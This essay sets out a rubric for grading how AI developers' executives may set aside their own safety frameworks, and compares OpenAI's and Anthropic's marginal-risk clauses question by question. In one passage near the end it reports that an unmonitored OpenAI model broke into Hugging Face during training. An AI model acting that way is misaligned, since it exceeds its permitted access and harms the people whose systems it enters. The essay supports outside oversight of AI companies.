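| On what grounds? | Facts that others can check, with a limit on how far safeguards may fall | Leaders must give reasons, but there is no such limit | Any grounds, or none |
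| With what record? | Staff must record the evidence and advice before the decision | Staff normally keep a record, but leaders can decide without one | None required |
| Who must hear about it, and when? | An independent body beforehand, and the public by a fixed deadline | An independent body or the public, but not both on those terms | Nobody outside management |
| Who can reverse it? | An independent body can stop it beforehand and undo it later | An independent body can do one of these | The rules give nobody this power |
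| Who appoints the people who check it? | People other than the executive | The executive has a share in the choice | The executive, or the rules do not specify |
| How have leaders used the power? | An independent reviewer has checked the departures the company disclosed | The company disclosed its departures, but nobody outside checked them | Someone else exposed a departure the company had hidden |

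The first seven questions concern design, so a grader can answer them from published rules. The grader then takes the median of the seven grades as the design grade. Observed use gets a separate grade, because even a well-designed rule may fail in practice. If there is no evidence that leaders have ever used the power, the grader marks its use as "untested" rather than treating the lack of evidence as a clean record.

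A leader can often reach the same result by more than one route. The grader should assess each route and give the company the grade of the weakest one, because a leader who wants to avoid scrutiny will choose it.

### When one failure caps the grade

Three failures limit the overall grade, however good the other answers are:

- If one executive can depart alone, the grade can be no higher than partial.
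- If that executive can do so without anyone outside management having to hear about it, the grade is weak.
- If evidence establishes that a senior leader concealed a departure, the grade is weak, however small the departure was. It stays weak until an outside reviewer confirms that the company has fixed the cause.

The caps on acting alone and in secret follow COSO's reasoning about major deficiencies, because no other safeguard can reliably restrain a leader who can act without anyone's agreement and without telling anyone outside management. The cap on concealment follows the PCAOB's treatment of fraud by senior management. It does not apply to honest mistakes or to departures the company reported promptly.

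Other failures do not need a cap. For example, if a company has a poor record of a decision its board approved in advance, the directors can still explain what they approved and why.

### The marginal-risk clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic

Marginal-risk clauses are a useful test because both companies have one, and each clause is stronger than the other in some respects. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism within a day of publication.

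Each company also has an easier option. OpenAI can avoid the conditions of section 4.3 if its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) takes rivals' models into account when making an ordinary finding that safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic can avoid seeking approval from its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk is not a major factor in the decision.

| Question | OpenAI: section 4.3 | OpenAI: ordinary finding | Anthropic: major role | Anthropic: lesser role |
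|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can depart | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Alone or not | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| Grounds | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Record | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Disclosure | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Reversal | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Appointment | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| **Design grade after caps** | **Partial** | **Weak** | **Strong** | **Partial** |
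| Observed use | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Anthropic is stronger on who decides and with whom, because its chief executive decides jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer and in major cases needs the approval of the board and trust. OpenAI's chief executive or an unnamed delegate can act alone. OpenAI's grade on whether one person can act alone would rise from weak to strong if the unpublished contract that gives its Safety and Security Committee a right of approval covers lowering a safeguard.

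**Grounds.** OpenAI is stronger here. Section 4.3 requires it to confirm facts about another company's system and keep its own safeguards more protective than that company's. With enough evidence, an outsider could show that it had broken either requirement. The condition that overall risk must not "meaningfully" increase is much harder to check. The clause is also broader than the sentence Fortune quoted, which refers to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. OpenAI can invoke the clause when a rival has developed such a system but not released it, although it would be difficult to confirm the safeguards on a model that nobody outside the company can use.

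Anthropic must give reasons, but the clause does not require any particular claim about a competitor to be true. It also sets no minimum level of safeguards, although Anthropic's separate promise on chemical and biological weapons sets one for that danger.

Anthropic's requirements for a written record are stronger. Its executives must have a written Risk Report and internal criticism before they decide, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can decide without the SAG's written reasoning. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly fills this gap by requiring the company to justify in writing why it accepts the remaining risk of the models the framework covers. The framework has no marginal-risk clause, so this requirement applies whatever OpenAI's competitors are doing.

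**Disclosure.** Both companies earn a partial grade under their main procedures. OpenAI must tell the public about an adjustment under section 4.3 but does not have to tell its board first. In major cases, Anthropic must tell its board and trust first, but it tells the public only in the Risk Report, with no deadline tied to the date of the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models.

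OpenAI's ordinary finding is the closest call in the comparison. The company publishes its reasoning for major deployments, which might show that rivals' models influenced the decision. But OpenAI does not have to announce that it accepted weaker safeguards for this reason, so the grade is weak. A grader who considered the published reasoning sufficient would change the grade to partial, which would also raise OpenAI's overall grade to partial.

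OpenAI is stronger on reversal because the SSC can halt a release beforehand and the board can reverse a decision later. Anthropic's policy expressly gives its board and trust only the power to halt a release beforehand, and only in major cases. If we also counted the ordinary powers of company directors, Anthropic's grade for reversal in lesser cases would rise to partial, but its overall grade would stay the same.

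Anthropic does better on appointment when the trust is involved, because the trustees elect their own successors and a majority of the company's board. In lesser cases, the main check on the chief executive is the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the policy does not specify who appoints that person. The OpenAI Foundation's directors, who include Sam Altman, choose their fellow directors.

**Observed use.** Neither company appears to have announced using its clause. OpenAI's first announcement about Astra in August 2026 tightened controls and did not cite competitors as a reason to relax them. Anthropic's July policy still described the problem behind its clause as one that had not yet arisen.

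Anthropic is more likely than OpenAI to produce evidence about its past judgement. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must review its decisions since the last report to use certain models inside the company, including whether those decisions still appear reasonable in light of new information. This resembles the auditors' review of old estimates, except that Anthropic reviews its own decisions. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models under the European code. That update concerns whether the risk is still acceptable, so OpenAI could complete it without asking whether the original decision was sound.

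If each company is graded on its weaker route, Anthropic's overall grade is partial and OpenAI's is weak. An average would almost hide the difference, because with two points for strong, one for partial and none for weak, OpenAI's ordinary finding scores 6 out of 14 and Anthropic's lesser-role procedure scores 7. The cap separates them because OpenAI's chief executive can act alone without having to disclose that rivals' risks lowered the standard.

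Anthropic could reach a strong grade just by requiring approval from the board and trust whenever a decision relies on marginal risk at all. Williams and Freund describe the rule in version 3.0 in nearly these terms, saying it covers decisions "partly based" on marginal risk. But version 3.4 requires the approvals only when marginal risk plays "a major role", and its changelog lists no change on this point, so they probably simplified the rule.

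OpenAI could reach a partial grade by publicly acknowledging every case in which rivals' models lead it to accept weaker safeguards. For a strong grade, it would have to apply all the conditions of section 4.3 to those cases and require the SSC's consent and a written record before each decision. It could make these changes in the revision it promised in August.

### Could a company hide its discretion to get a better grade?

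A company might delete an explicit clause and keep the same power in a vague one. Grading every route to that power removes much of the incentive to do this. If OpenAI deleted section 4.3, its leaders could still count rivals' risks in an ordinary finding, so its grade would stay weak. The public would also lose OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment. The grader should also count it as a weakness when a framework doesn't say who decides or who must be told, so that companies have less incentive to leave these details out.

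This only partly solves the problem, because leaders can influence the judgement that triggers a rule. Anthropic must give its additional explanations about competitors only if it determines that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. A company that wanted to avoid those explanations could call the risk moderate. A reviewer with access to internal drafts could check whether experts had called it high before executives became involved. A grader who has only the published report cannot check this or detect a private instruction to change the wording.

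### Could a company earn a good grade with paperwork?

Enron would have earned credit on some of the design questions because it had approval sheets for its chief financial officer's deals. A grader should therefore also look for evidence that a check has changed a decision. They could ask how often the approvers refused, delayed or amended a proposal, and compare a sample of approvals with the evidence available at the time. Zico Kolter's testimony that the SSC twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model is useful evidence of this kind.

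The absence of refusals is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that a check is ineffective. If one proposal in ten should be rejected, even perfect reviewers have about a 12 percent chance of finding nothing to reject in 20 independent proposals (0.9^20). Staff may also withdraw weak proposals because they expect a refusal, so an effective check may leave few refusals to count.

Access is again the main limit. OpenAI's protocols for the four outside organisations it admitted in November cover talking to employees, resolving disputes and publishing findings, so those organisations could provide better evidence than a written policy. However, they were assigned to assess models, safeguards and monitoring, and may not see how the chief executive reaches a release decision. Until someone examines those decisions, a strong design grade shows only that the rules would work if people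 followed them.

### Would honest companies do worse?

A grader who only counted departures would punish companies that report their own, as Anthropic did in October 2024. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. It was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

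The grade for observed use reduces this problem because a company that discloses its own departures gets a better grade than one whose departures are exposed by others. Suppose two developers each depart from their frameworks five times. The first reports all five and earns a partial grade for use, or a strong one if an independent reviewer checks them. The second reports none, and a journalist discovers one that its chief executive had concealed. The second developer's grade for use is weak, and the cap makes its overall grade weak too. A count of known departures would have ranked the second developer ahead, because only one of its five was known.

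If nobody discovers any of the second developer's departures, its grade for use is "untested" and its design grade is unaffected. The grader can refuse to call that a clean record but cannot tell that the company is dishonest. A developer could also report trivial departures to appear open while hiding a serious one. An outside reviewer could check for this by comparing the published list with a complete log of decisions, but there is no good remedy without access to that log.

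Candour can also harm a company in ways that graders cannot control. An admission may give a regulator grounds for an investigation, help a rival win customers or provide evidence for a lawsuit. Graders can avoid adding to this harm by publishing the reason for each grade and counting prompt disclosure in the company's favour. They should still lower the design grade if the disclosure shows that one person can set the framework aside alone, because that power is dangerous even when the company is honest about it.
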